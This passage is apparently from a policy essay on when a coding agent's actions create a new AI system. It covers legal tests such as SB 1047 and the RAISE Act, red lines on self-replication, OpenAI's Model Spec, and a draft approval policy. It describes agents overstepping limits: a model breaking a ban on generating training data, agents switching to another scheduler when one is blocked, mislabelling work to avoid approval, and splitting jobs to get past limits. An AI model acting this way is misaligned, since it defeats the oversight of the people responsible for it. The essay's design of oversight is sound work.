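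SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, classified models in more detail. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, and it distinguished derivatives of those models from new models.

| Change to a covered model | Result under SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Copying it without changes | Derivative |
| Modifying it after training without fine-tuning | Derivative |
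| Combining it with other software | Derivative |
| Fine-tuning it with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Derivative |
| Fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million | New covered model |

The bill's threshold for a new model was 3 × 10²⁵, or 30% of 10²⁶, which is close to the EU's one third, but it didn't rise with the size of the original. The definition of a derivative was much broader. It included a model combined with other software, so an agent running on a covered model would arguably have counted as a derivative even if nobody had changed the weights. The bill used this definition to extend the original developer's duties to later versions, including a duty to be able to shut down the derivatives the developer controlled. The definition would have been a poor basis for deciding what an agent may create, because it would have covered ordinary search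 subagents.

Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and didn't account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also argued that smaller, specialised models could be equally or more dangerous. The same objection applies to the EU's one-third threshold, although the AI Act's separate rules for systems partly address it.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included another test. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made from them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Distillation can transfer abilities without copying any weights, so a rule about modified copies would not cover it. The EU's guidelines don't require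 a developer to count the computing that went into the larger model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the June text may not match what the act now covers.

The coding agent in the ticket example also trained a small model on a larger model's answers. But the small model learned only to name a team, and training it would have cost a tiny fraction of $5 million.

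## Which features could mark the creation of a new AI system

Legal tests tell a company what duties it has after it changes a model or system. Lawmakers didn't write them to tell an engineer whether an agent has just created another AI system. Six features of an action could help to decide that. Stated as tests, they are:

1. Weights: the action changes a model's weights or adds new ones.
2. Persistence: something the action produced is still usable after the task ends.
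3. Authority: the result has its own credentials or permissions, separate from those of whoever started it.
4. Independence: the result can keep running after someone stops its parent.
5. Difference: the result's capabilities or behaviour differ materially from those of the original, meaning the model or agent that its maker started from.
6. Outsiders: people who aren't working on the task will use the result or feel its effects.

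Applied to the ticket example, the tests give these answers:

| Step | Weights | Persistence | Authority | Independence | Difference | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Search subagents | No | No, apart from logs | No | No | No | No |
| (b) Labelling | No | Yes, the labels | No | No | No | Arguably, because customers' messages go to another company |
| (c) Reviewer definition | No | Yes | No | No, nothing is running | Arguably | Yes, if colleagues receive the file |
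| (d) Script | No | Yes | No | No, nothing is running | No | No |
| (e) Training run | Yes | Yes | No | The run might, but the checkpoint does nothing by itself | Yes | Not yet |
| (f) Scheduled sorter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not from the checkpoint | Yes |

The tests all give the same result only for the search subagents. Their results differ most for steps (e) and (f), because "creating an AI system" can mean making something or putting it to use. The weights and difference tests are about making, so they count the training run as creation, while the tests for authority, independence and outsiders are about use and count the scheduled sorter. The two steps could be months apart, and different people could take them. EU law similarly has separate rules for developing a model and for putting a system into service.

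### Where each test goes wrong

The easiest test to apply is whether a model's weights changed. But this test would count a one-minute trial training run as creating a new system, even if the agent discards the result. It would miss an exact copy of a model on another server. It would also miss a permanent agent that someone makes without training, such as an unchanged commercial model given a system prompt, a schedule and a login, which could answer customers for years. *When Child Inherits* describes an agent's state by its role, capabilities, memory, lifespan and way of interacting with others, but not its weights.

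The persistence test covers five of the six steps, including a file of labels, so it is too broad to be much use. A company could narrow it to things that can act once someone starts them, which would leave the reviewer, the checkpoint and the sorter. Even then, the test would not cover a model that an agent trains, uses to sort a backlog of 50,000 tickets and deletes before the session ends, although the model would have affected every customer with a ticket in the backlog.

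Authority better indicates what a system can do to a company. But a test of authority misses a capable checkpoint stored unused on a disk, which anyone with access could copy and run. It also wrongly covers a read-only search subagent with its own identity, which Reid and colleagues recommend for every agent. A rule based on this test alone would encourage bad practice, because an agent could avoid the rule by running the sorter under the engineer's login.

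The independence test wrongly counts a batch of software tests as a new AI system if the batch keeps running after the agent that launched it has crashed. The result can also depend on the framework, because OpenClaw passes a cancellation down to all of an agent's descendants and so stops subagents that would survive in other frameworks. The test also misses a long-lived subagent whose parent never stops. *When Child Inherits* calls an agent "session-based" if it keeps up a continuing conversation, such as a chat in a messaging app, and such an agent can supervise subagents for as long as the conversation lasts.

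The result of the difference test depends on the baseline. The sorter is the same as the checkpoint, very different from the small model before training, and far less capable than the coding agent that built it. The test can also count very minor actions as creation. In PostTrainBench, a few worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the base models' average score, but people wouldn't ordinarily call adding them the creation of an AI system. The test misses exact copies, because they don't differ from the original.

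The outsiders test comes closest to the reason for having a rule, but it covers much ordinary software work. For example, an agent that corrects a price on a website affects people outside the task. The test also misses a powerful model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, and people outside the laboratory might learn of that model only after something has gone wrong.

No single test works well, but requiring both independence and authority would identify step (f) and the permanent agent made by prompting, but not the other five steps. It would miss the checkpoint on the disk and a sorter that borrowed the engineer's login. The checkpoint is a reason to treat models separately from running systems. Borrowed logins are a problem whatever the agent has built, and a company can forbid them directly.

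### Writing a script before anyone runs it

The script in step (d) changes nothing until someone runs it, and many scripts never produce a model. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 usually rewrote its script several times for each task. If writing each version counted as creating an AI system, an agent could be said to create several systems in one night, even though it might produce only one usable model.

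An exception is a file that will run without another decision. Some companies have software that runs every script in a certain folder each night. An agent that saves a training script there has in effect launched a training run, and the save is the last point at which anyone could easily have stopped it. Agent definitions can work the same way, because Claude Code may start using a new one without a person asking it to.

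A script that trains a model should count as preparation if a person who knows what it is for still has to decide whether to run it, and as execution otherwise. An engineer who runs a file called `update_tools.py` without opening it hasn't decided to train a model. If one agent writes the script and another runs it, no person has made that decision either, so this also counts as execution.

This makes the same text file harmless in one folder and the creation of a new AI system in another. Some may object to that, but people already treat code the same way. A command that deletes the customer database causes no trouble in a programmer's private file, but it does in a file that the company's servers run every hour.

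### Whether a human asked for it

Even if the engineer had asked for the sorter by name, it would do the same things, reading the same messages with the same login, and somebody would still have to look after it. A human request therefore doesn't determine whether an agent has created an AI system, though it can help determine whether the agent had permission.

Requests also vary in how explicitly they call for a new system. The engineer could have asked for one directly by writing "Train a model and schedule it to run every five minutes". The actual request, "Improve the sorting of support tickets", gave a goal and left the means to the agent. At the other extreme, the agent could have been fixing a typo when it decided that the company needed a sorter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats this as a difference in autonomy, where some requests prescribe the sub-tasks and others grant complete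 freedom in pursuing them. Most of the difficult cases will be in the middle, where the agent chose to create something that the person would plausibly have wanted.

An agent's initiative does matter as evidence about the agent. If it builds a sorter that nobody asked for, the company has reason to check what else it has built. Even if the sorter is harmless, the agent has shown that it will go beyond its task, and the next thing it builds could do harm.

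A system should not be exempt just because a human requested it. A person can ask for something dangerous, or approve it without understanding it. Participants in a closed discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries expected some governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight was enough to avoid a prohibition (The Future Society, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 2026). An exemption for requested systems would make that very easy, because one engineer's approval could exempt a system of any size.

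### Many small steps

An agent can create a new AI system through a series of permitted steps. In the ticket example, the company might have allowed its agents to read tickets, write scripts, use one GPU, create logins for testing and schedule jobs. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent build a new system and put it into service without anyone approving it.

The problem gets worse when several agents share the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. In a long chain of agents, each can follow a request that looks acceptable while a small misunderstanding grows. The paper proposes that agents stop and question a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in its context. This could help at step (f) if the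 scheduling agent can see what the earlier agents have done. An agent that receives only the instruction "run this program every five minutes" has little reason to question it.

Repeated small changes to one system are a different problem, and a little arithmetic shows why checking each change isn't enough. Suppose the coding agent retrains the sorter every day. Let d(v, w) be the share of tickets that versions v and w send to different teams, and suppose the company allows any update that changes the team for at most 2% of tickets. After n updates, the rule guarantees only that

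d(v₀, vₙ) ≤ n × 2%

where v₀ is the version that the company approved and vₙ is the current one. After 30 days, the sorter could be sending up to 60% of tickets to a different team from the one v₀ would have chosen, without ever having broken the rule. Some changes would probably cancel out, but nothing requires them to. The company can fix this by comparing each new version with v₀ as well as with the previous day's. It might set a limit of 10% on the total and require a new approval beyond that.

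California's SB 53 applies the same principle to computing power by counting later fine-tuning together with the original training run. But a long enough project will eventually exceed any limit on the total, so the company also has to decide when to restart the count. The last version that a person tested and approved is a sensible starting point, because someone knew what the system did at that stage.

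### Red lines on copying and self-improvement

For cases much more serious than a ticket sorter, scientists and politicians have proposed limits, often called red lines, that would prohibit some kinds of AI behaviour or development altogether. An early proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials. The officials responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI.

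The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is "autonomous replication or improvement". Under it, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". The red line covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

This wording limits what a system is able to do, so a system could cross the line before it had copied anything. Developers bear the burden of showing, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross it. The wording also requires both approval and assistance. A person who clicks "yes" and then leaves the agent to do everything has given approval, but it is hard to see how they have assisted.

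The part about new systems is a difference test that compares a new system's abilities with its creator's. The ticket sorter falls outside the prohibition because it is far less capable than the coding agent. The small models in PostTrainBench were also much weaker than the agents that trained them. Read literally, the part about copies could cover the three search subagents unless the engineer had approved and assisted, because a subagent that runs on the same model as its parent is arguably a copy. The scientists were presumably worried about models copying themselves beyond human control, which is closer to the independence test, but the text doesn't limit the prohibition to that.

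IDAIS has a separate red line against a system taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence. An agent that gave itself new credentials would fit more naturally under this red line, so the statement in effect includes an authority test as well.

A year later, the World Economic Forum (2025) gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line on AI behaviour. The phrase still covers copying, but it replaces "approval and assistance" with authorisation, which implies that a person would only have to permit the copy, not help make it. It doesn't cover a model that improves itself without making a copy.

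Participants in the discussion that The Future Society organised in December 2025 went further on improvement. One proposal was to ban models that update their own weights in real time, including "online learning", in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. This weights test has no exception for human approval. Read literally, it would prohibit a spam filter that learns whenever a user marks a message but allow an agent to rewrite its own prompts every night. Another proposal, an authority test, would keep advanced models from directly controlling the hardware they run on or using large financial and cloud computing services. The participants didn't all agree on these ideas, and some pointed out that a capable model could get around such limits by exploiting a weakness in its hosting software or persuading a person to act for it.

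In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a prohibition. The signatories were worried about speed, which none of the six tests measures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, followed from that statement. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would help the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

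Several proposals appeared within nine days in September 2026. On the 21st, more than 20 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks countries to consider an international institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI crosses "capability thresholds". The proposal therefore depends on what a system can do rather than how it was created, and the statement doesn't mention copying or self-improvement.

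Two days later, US lawmakers presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This line is also based on capability, so it would apply whether people or agents had built the system, and regardless of who had approved it.

AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which a group of civil society organisations signed, again focuses on the process. It calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, using a common threshold that independent experts verify. The statement objects that companies currently set their own limits and judge whether they have kept to them. It also asks for safety requirements on systems that a company uses only internally, which a test based on use by outsiders would miss.

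The Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna planned to introduce, comes closest to a rule about initiative. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, as well as models that, without a person's involvement, alter their basic goals or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. Developers would have to wait for federal safeguards and a new agency's approval. The part about shutdown controls resembles the independence test, and it would apply even if the model's weights stayed the same. Khanna had shared only a summary, so the bill's wording could differ.

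Between 2024 and 2026, the emphasis moved from copying towards improvement and capability. This makes sense because agents now do a growing share of AI research, and a stronger successor is more worrying than an exact copy of a weak model. But none of these proposals would clearly prohibit the scheduled sorter. They were meant to prevent a loss of control over very capable AI, and a company that adopted one as its only rule for coding agents would have no rule for most of what those agents create.

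### One bright line or several grades

A bright line is a rule that leaves no room for exceptions or judgement, such as "no agent may start a training run". The best argument for one is that people and agents are bad at judging exceptions under pressure. An agent seven hours into a failing task can usually find a reason why the next step is harmless. So can a company that is falling behind its competitors, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone. A bright line applies however good the reason is. Outsiders can also check more easily whether an agent started a training run than whether it used good judgement in doing so.

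One objection to a clear rule is that it can still draw the line in the wrong place, and that an agent can break it anyway. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted a clear ban on generating training data with its OpenAI key, then generated the data hours later. Participants in The Future Society's discussion also objected that self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any threshold would be arbitrary. A threshold based on the amount of computing used will gradually become less meaningful as training methods become more efficient.

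Grades make it possible to match the amount of oversight to the risk. *Intelligent AI Delegation* takes this idea from contingency theory, which holds that no single way of organising work is always best. The paper describes tasks by features such as how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Saving a reviewer definition is easy to check and undo, since an engineer can read the file and delete it. Scheduling the sorter is harder to check and undo, because customers may have waited weeks before anyone notices a mistake.

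Research on self-improvement also supports treating the creation of a new AI system as a matter of degree. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, argues that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate very different ambitions. It classifies the work by how far humans remain involved and by what the system improves, which might be its behaviour in use, its trained policy, the evaluator that judges it or the research process itself. An agent that revises its own notes with an engineer watching is at one end, and an agent that runs a research programme unattended is at the other. A single cutoff would have to place every case between them on one side or the other.

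The main objection to grades is that someone has to assign them. The agent doing the work often knows most about what it has built, but it also has a task to finish, and it may well call the sorter a "scheduled script" if that avoids a two-day wait for approval. This is a reason to base grades on facts that other software can check, such as whether a login exists, rather than on the agent's description. A less serious objection is that grades create more boundaries to argue about. But a system in the wrong grade still gets some scrutiny, so a mistake does less harm than it would with a single line, where a misplaced system may get none.

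There is no agreed scheme yet. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, reports broad agreement that systems capable of improving themselves need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should be. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series from the project, Jackson asks how to tell such systems apart from routine AI development and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

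The two approaches can be combined. The Future Society's participants suggested "capability-based stop-gaps", under which stricter limits would apply automatically once a system reached a specified level of ability. A bright line suits the few cases where one mistake could be irreversible, such as an agent building a system as capable as itself with no human involved. For the ticket sorter, which the company can switch off and replace, a grade that requires an engineer's approval before deployment would be enough.

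## Writing the boundary into instructions and permissions

A company has two ways to make its coding agent get approval for the ticket sorter. It can instruct the agent to ask first, or it can set up the job scheduler so that the agent can't use it without approval. An instruction can cover cases nobody foresaw, and a permission still works when the agent ignores the instruction.

### OpenAI's rules for agents

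OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version requires an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that the agent and the user both understand (OpenAI, 2025). The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money or data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. The agent must stay within the scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

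Some activities need explicit authorisation. OpenAI's examples are hacking, deception, acquiring resources, spawning sub-agents and self-modification. An agent that delegates work must also make sure its sub-agents, and any sub-agents those create, keep to the same scope and obey later changes to it, including requests to stop.

These rules are at "root" level, the highest of five, so developers and users can't override them. Developers and users can still give the authorisation that the rules require. An agent's own messages have no authority, so the agent can't authorise sub-agents by writing them into its plan.

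The list of high-risk activities fits the ticket example badly. Read literally, it rules out step (a) unless someone has authorised sub-agents, although three read-only searches are among the least consequential things the agent does. Its examples don't cover training the small model in step (e), because that model is neither a sub-agent nor a modified version of the coding agent. The list is open-ended, so an agent could still judge training to be high-risk. Step (f) arguably counts as acquiring resources, since the agent creates a login.

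Another root-level rule deals with step (f) better. An agent may not pursue goals that its instructions don't state or logically require. "Improve the sorting of support tickets" doesn't logically require a new model, because better code might have been enough. Under this rule, the agent should have asked before putting the sorter into service.

OpenAI also proposed recording each scope in a fixed format that software can check, and named five fields. For the ticket example, the record might look like this:

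```
allowed_tools: read_files, edit_files, start_subagent,
               labelling_model, gpu_job
latest_time: 18:00 today
max_cost: $50
tool_constraints: subagents may only read files
additional_details: Improve the ticket-sorting code. Do not
                    change how live tickets are sorted.
```

If an instruction gives subagents "the same scope" as their parent, a spending limit may apply to each agent separately. A parent and three subagents with a limit of $50 each could then spend $200 between them. A company that wants to cap total spending at $50 should therefore write "$50 in total, including subagents".

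The other gap is in the time limit. OpenAI required every scope to have a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The timer would stop the coding agent at six o'clock but not the sorter it had already scheduled. A sixth field, perhaps called `may_remain`, could list what the agent may leave behind. For this job, the entry would be "code changes only".

### What changed in 2026

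In its 18 August 2026 update, OpenAI mainly revised its guidance on teenagers, false premises and models' descriptions of their own limits. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules for agents, only "a few other small changes".

OpenAI made larger changes on 29 October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compares the new text with the August version. A new root-level principle requires the model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. The model may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The principle also protects human control over future models, so an agent that trained a successor and left that fact out of its report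 would probably violate it.

OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. The model now needs "explicit and specific" permission for a side effect that burdens the user well beyond what the request implies, or that harms others more than social norms allow. The sorter plausibly needs permission under the first condition, because the company now has to maintain a model and protect a login, neither of which the engineer asked for.

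*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new text also instructs the model not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This closes an obvious loophole, in which an agent that isn't allowed to schedule a job asks another agent to do it. Mowshowitz regrets the change to the side-effects rule, though he relays the opinion of Anthropic's model Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

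Neither comparison mentions whether OpenAI kept the clause on spawning sub-agents. OpenAI has published eight versions since May 2024, so a company that bases its policy on the clause's wording should note which version it used.

However it is worded, the *Model Spec* doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as described. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a target, usually up to three months ahead of how current models behave. Training can lag behind the text or teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and can't cover every situation. The *Model Spec* also covers only the model, not the whole product, which has other safeguards such as monitoring. A company that needs to be sure an agent can't schedule a job should therefore withhold access to the scheduler.

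### When a product turns subagents on

A rule that requires explicit authorisation for subagents is hard to apply to a product that starts them by itself. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface, the developer has to turn the feature on for each request, and the root agent can then decide when to delegate. OpenAI gives two example messages that a developer can add to control when it does. One forbids subagents unless the user explicitly asks for subagents, delegation or parallel work. The other says that "proactive" delegation is active and that the model should use subagents whenever they would materially improve speed or quality.

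The second message is explicit authorisation under the October 2025 rules, because a developer's instructions count. The user may still not know that subagents exist. If the developer turns the feature on without adding a message, the only instructions about spawning come from OpenAI, which would then be supplying the authorisation as well as the prohibition. This is reasonable to accept, because the developer deliberately turned the feature on and could read what it does.

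A product that has subagents turned on by default is a weaker case, because it may be that neither the user nor their employer chose the setting. OpenAI allows a product's design to set the scope. Its example is a user who asks ChatGPT to fix a memory leak while the screen shows ChatGPT connected to their coding app with "auto-apply code" selected. The user can see the setting and knows what it will do.

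By that standard, a default authorises subagents only if the user can see that it is on, and only for what a user would expect from it. An engineer who knows that a coding agent works in parallel can expect temporary helpers with no more access than the agent has. The engineer hasn't agreed to a new agent with its own login, even if the same tool can create both.

The authorisation should also state a maximum number of subagents. OpenAI's interface doesn't cap the total, so "You may use subagents" could mean three or three hundred. Wording such as "up to ten subagents for this request" gives the user a limit that software can check by counting subagents.

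Stopping work in this interface also takes more than one command, because an agent can restart a subagent after interrupting it. A request to stop has to reach the agents doing the work and every agent that could restart it.

In Claude Code, no agent's message counts as the user's approval. This rule prevents a chain of agents from approving one another's actions, but the engineer still has to notice what each approval allows.

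### Rules based on purpose

Some rules permit or forbid the same action depending on its purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have terms that restrict training competing models on their models' outputs. A company using one of these models for step (b) has to check the terms before it trains anything on the labels.

Suppose two companies have agents that send 5,000 texts to a provider's model, save the answers and fine-tune a small model on them. One company is making a ticket sorter for its own staff, and the other wants to sell a general chatbot to compete with the provider. The scripts could be almost identical, so someone would have to look at the training data, and perhaps the business plan, to tell the two apart.

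The purpose can also change after training. If the first company started selling its ticket sorter, and the provider sold a similar product, the company would need to review the terms again. An agent asked only to label some tickets wouldn't know this. It makes more sense for a person to decide which providers the company may use for which purposes, and to give the agent that list.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Whether an action breaks this rule depends on the purpose of the work. Using the new model to fine-tune a ticket sorter on the first day wouldn't obviously break it, but using the same steps to improve the next frontier model would.

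It is easy to check whether 14 days have passed, but harder to classify the research. A faster training script could help a safety experiment this week and the next large model a month later. A researcher might also have an older model write the script and ask the new one only to review it. Someone at the company has to decide whether such cases count, preferably before the work begins.

A purpose rule works best when the people who must follow it know the purpose. It is much weaker as an instruction to an agent, because an agent usually has to rely on what people tell it about the purpose. For agents, the company can add purpose as a condition to a rule about actions. For example, the agent might need approval for any large training run, and the engineer would have to state the run's purpose in the request.

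### Thresholds based on what a model can do

AI companies also set risk thresholds for their models, including thresholds for how much AI research a model is capable of doing. OpenAI distinguishes its Preparedness Framework, which covers risks from frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require, from the *Model Spec*, which covers how models should behave. Thresholds like those in the Preparedness Framework impose duties on the company, such as further testing or better security, but don't determine whether an agent may start a training run.

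Companies have good reasons to measure a model's ability. They must choose safeguards before release, when the model hasn't yet done anything outside their tests. The ability also remains when the instructions change. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the system prompt that limited it, and it could still do AI research.

But an agent's ability is a poor guide to the harm it can do in a particular company. An agent that can train a model in ten hours can't do so if the company gives it no access to a GPU. A much weaker agent with access to the scheduler could download an existing model and put it in charge of every incoming ticket, because step (f) requires little skill once the model exists.

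The two kinds of rule can still work together, with a threshold determining which permissions apply. For example, a company might let agents run small training jobs without approval, but require approval for every training job once a model scores above a certain level on tests of AI research.

### A first draft of a policy

The following policy is an illustration for the company in the ticket example, and no real company has adopted it. It has three levels.

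> The agent may start subagents and write and test code. It may also send data to an approved outside model, save or change an agent definition, or run a training job of up to two GPU-hours, but it must record each of these actions. It must get approval before it runs a longer training job, creates a login, or puts a model or agent into service.

Two GPU-hours is plenty for this task. By the earlier estimates of the run's compute and an H100's speed, the training itself takes

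3 × 10¹⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 75 seconds

The agent could make dozens of attempts within the limit, even with time for loading and testing the model.

The draft gives a plausible answer for each step. The agent may start the search subagents (a) and write the script (d) freely. It must record the labelling (b), the reviewer definition (c) and the training run (e), and get approval before it schedules the sorter (f).

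Step (c) raises a problem, however, because saving the reviewer in the project's shared folder can set it to work for colleagues, which looks more like deploying an agent than saving a file. The policy should therefore distinguish between definitions that only one user can run and those that others will receive. The company can review shared definitions through the process it already requires for changes to shared code, so the engineer has no extra request to answer.

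### Too many requests for approval

OpenAI warned in October 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything. A stricter version of the draft shows how quickly the requests add up. Suppose the agent needed approval for each of three subagents, one definition, eight training runs, and the sorter's model, login and schedule. It would ask

3 + 1 + 8 + 3 = 15

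times. The eight training runs are realistic, since agents in PostTrainBench often rewrote their scripts several times. By the time the request about the login appeared, the engineer would have approved at least a dozen harmless things.

The first draft avoids most of this but still treats the login and the deployment as two requests, though neither makes much sense without the other. It would also require approval for every temporary login the agent needs to test the ticket software, which could mean several approvals on an ordinary day.

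OpenAI's example of a business trip to London suggests a better approach. Before booking anything, the agent sends one message listing the flights, the hotel, the transfers, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether it has understood correctly. The coding agent could likewise send one request for the whole deployment, with invented figures here:

> I'd like to put the new ticket sorter into service. It will run every five minutes, reading each incoming ticket and choosing a team for it. On 500 tickets I kept out of training, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the current code. It needs its own login, with access only to the ticket database. You would be its owner. You can stop it by disabling the login and deleting the schedule. It will switch itself off after 90 days unless you renew it.

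This takes a minute to read and gives the engineer enough information to decide. The engineer might ask which tickets are in the 6%, since sending a fraud report to the wrong team matters more than misdirecting a question about opening hours. The policy can exempt test logins that expire within a day and can't reach live data.

### One job in many small pieces

The draft limits each training job to two GPU-hours but doesn't limit the number of jobs. An agent could run 50 jobs, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint, and use 100 GPU-hours without asking. It might do this without meaning to evade the limit, because saving a checkpoint and continuing later is normal practice. The limit should apply to the whole request, including work by subagents and any later sessions that continue it.

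When several agents share a job, the one that schedules `sort.py` may not know that it is deploying a model. OpenAI similarly says that its models rarely know a user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

A better rule would require the scheduling agent to get approval for any job that can still run after the session ends, whatever the program does. The agent can see whether a job meets this condition. But this brings back the first problem, because the rule would also cover the overnight tests that the company gave its agents the scheduler to run. An exception for jobs that end within 24 hours would let the tests run, but a 23-hour job could schedule its own replacement before it ended and so continue indefinitely. The exception therefore has to exclude jobs that can start or schedule others.

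That still doesn't cover an agent that uses a new model to sort the whole backlog, then deletes the model before the session ends. The policy needs a separate rule that applies the first time a new model handles real work, however briefly.

An approval can also expand over time beyond what the engineer agreed to. For example, the engineer might approve one version of the sorter, and the agent might then replace the model every night under the same approval. The approval should cover only the version and uses described in the request, plus any later changes within limits the engineer has accepted.

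### Instructions that drop out of the context

A policy in an agent's context works only while it remains there. In its October 2025 definitions, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still access. A similar loss of context may explain why an agent in PostTrainBench broke the ban on generating data with its API key.

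The October 2026 version adds guidance on context. The model should carry earlier preferences and corrections forward so that users don't have to repeat them, and should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It also shouldn't make unfounded claims about what it has stored or forgotten. These are sensible aims, but a model can't carry forward a preference or correction that is no longer in its context or memory.

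An obvious revision is to add the line "If you can't find a written approval, you don't have one." This helps an agent that still has the policy but has lost track of the conversation, and might otherwise mistake a vague note in its summary that the engineer was "happy with the sorter" for approval. It doesn't help an agent that has lost the whole policy.

For that case, the company has to change the permissions. The agent's normal account shouldn't be able to create lasting logins, schedule permanent jobs or let a new model write to the live ticket database. Even an agent that had forgotten every rule would then get an error message if it tried to deploy the sorter. An approval would grant the specific access the agent needs.

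When permissions block an action, the wording of the error message still matters, because a capable agent often treats an error as a technical problem to solve. If the company's scheduler refuses a job, for example, the agent might try the operating system's scheduler instead. The error message should therefore repeat the rule, make clear that the refusal is deliberate, and include instructions for requesting approval. The agent then gets the instruction when it needs it, even if it no longer has the original.

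If the engineer sets a special condition, such as writing "Don't use tickets that came in by email" in the first hour, the agent should add it to the scope record too. Software can then include the record in the context whenever it condenses a session or starts a subagent.

### The revised policy

With these changes, the illustrative policy becomes:

> You may start temporary subagents if they have no more access than you and stop when you stop. You may also write and test code, as long as running it does nothing covered by the rules below. Keep a record when you send data to an outside model, save or change an agent definition that only the current user can start, or train models. The company's list must permit the outside model, the data and the purpose, and training is limited to two GPU-hours in total for each request. Get approval before you train for longer than that, share an agent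 definition with other people, create a login or widen its access, let a new or retrained model handle real work even once, or leave anything that can run after the session ends. The normal code review counts as approval for sharing an agent definition. You don't need approval to create a test login that expires within a day and can't reach live data, or to leave a test running if it ends within 24 hours, can't reach live data and can't start or schedule another job. Under all these rules, work by your subagents, and by any agent you ask for help, counts as yours. One request can cover a whole deployment, but an approval covers only what the request describes. If you can't find a written approval, you don't have one. If the software blocks an action, stop and ask instead of looking for another way to do it.

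The six steps now come out as follows:

| Step | Level | What would move it to "approval first" |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Search subagents | Allowed | A subagent that keeps running after the session |
| (b) Labelling | Record | A provider or purpose that isn't on the list |
| (c) Reviewer definition | Record, if private | Saving it where colleagues will receive it |
| (d) Script | Allowed | Saving it in a folder whose contents run automatically every night |
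| (e) Training run | Record | More than two GPU-hours in total |
| (f) Scheduled sorter | Approval first | Already there |

The engineer receives one request for all six steps, and if the agent shares the reviewer, a colleague also sees the file in code review. The request comes before the new model sorts its first real ticket, when refusing it would waste only a few minutes of GPU time and some work on the code.

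Under the policy, an agent has to notice simple things, such as whether a job will outlast the session, rather than decide whether it has created a new AI system. The policy doesn't mention any of the six tests for a new system by name. It still depends on some judgement, since an agent could disagree with the engineer about what counts as real work. Sending the sorter's answers to the teams would be real work, while running it on yesterday's tickets to compare its answers with the staff's would be a test.

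The two-hour limit is arbitrary, but it suits a small sorter. A company whose business is training models would need a higher limit, or its engineers would soon be approving requests without reading them. A company that has never trained a model could set the limit to zero and lose very little.

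## Recording and monitoring what agents create

Nearly everything the coding agent creates leaves a trace in other software, so the company can check whether the agent followed the sample policy without relying on the agent's own reports.

### The trace each action leaves

Three organisations may hold these traces: the employer, the cloud provider that rents it computers and storage, and the provider of the coding agent's model.

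| Action | Trace | Employer sees it? | Cloud provider sees it? | Model provider sees it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a subagent | A spawn event with the parent's ID | Yes, in the agent software's logs | Usually not | Yes, if its servers start the subagent |
| Changing an agent definition | A changed file or API record | Yes | Only if it stores the file | Only if it stores the definition |
| Using a fine-tuning service | A job record and a charge | Yes, in its account | Only if it runs the service | Only if it runs the service |
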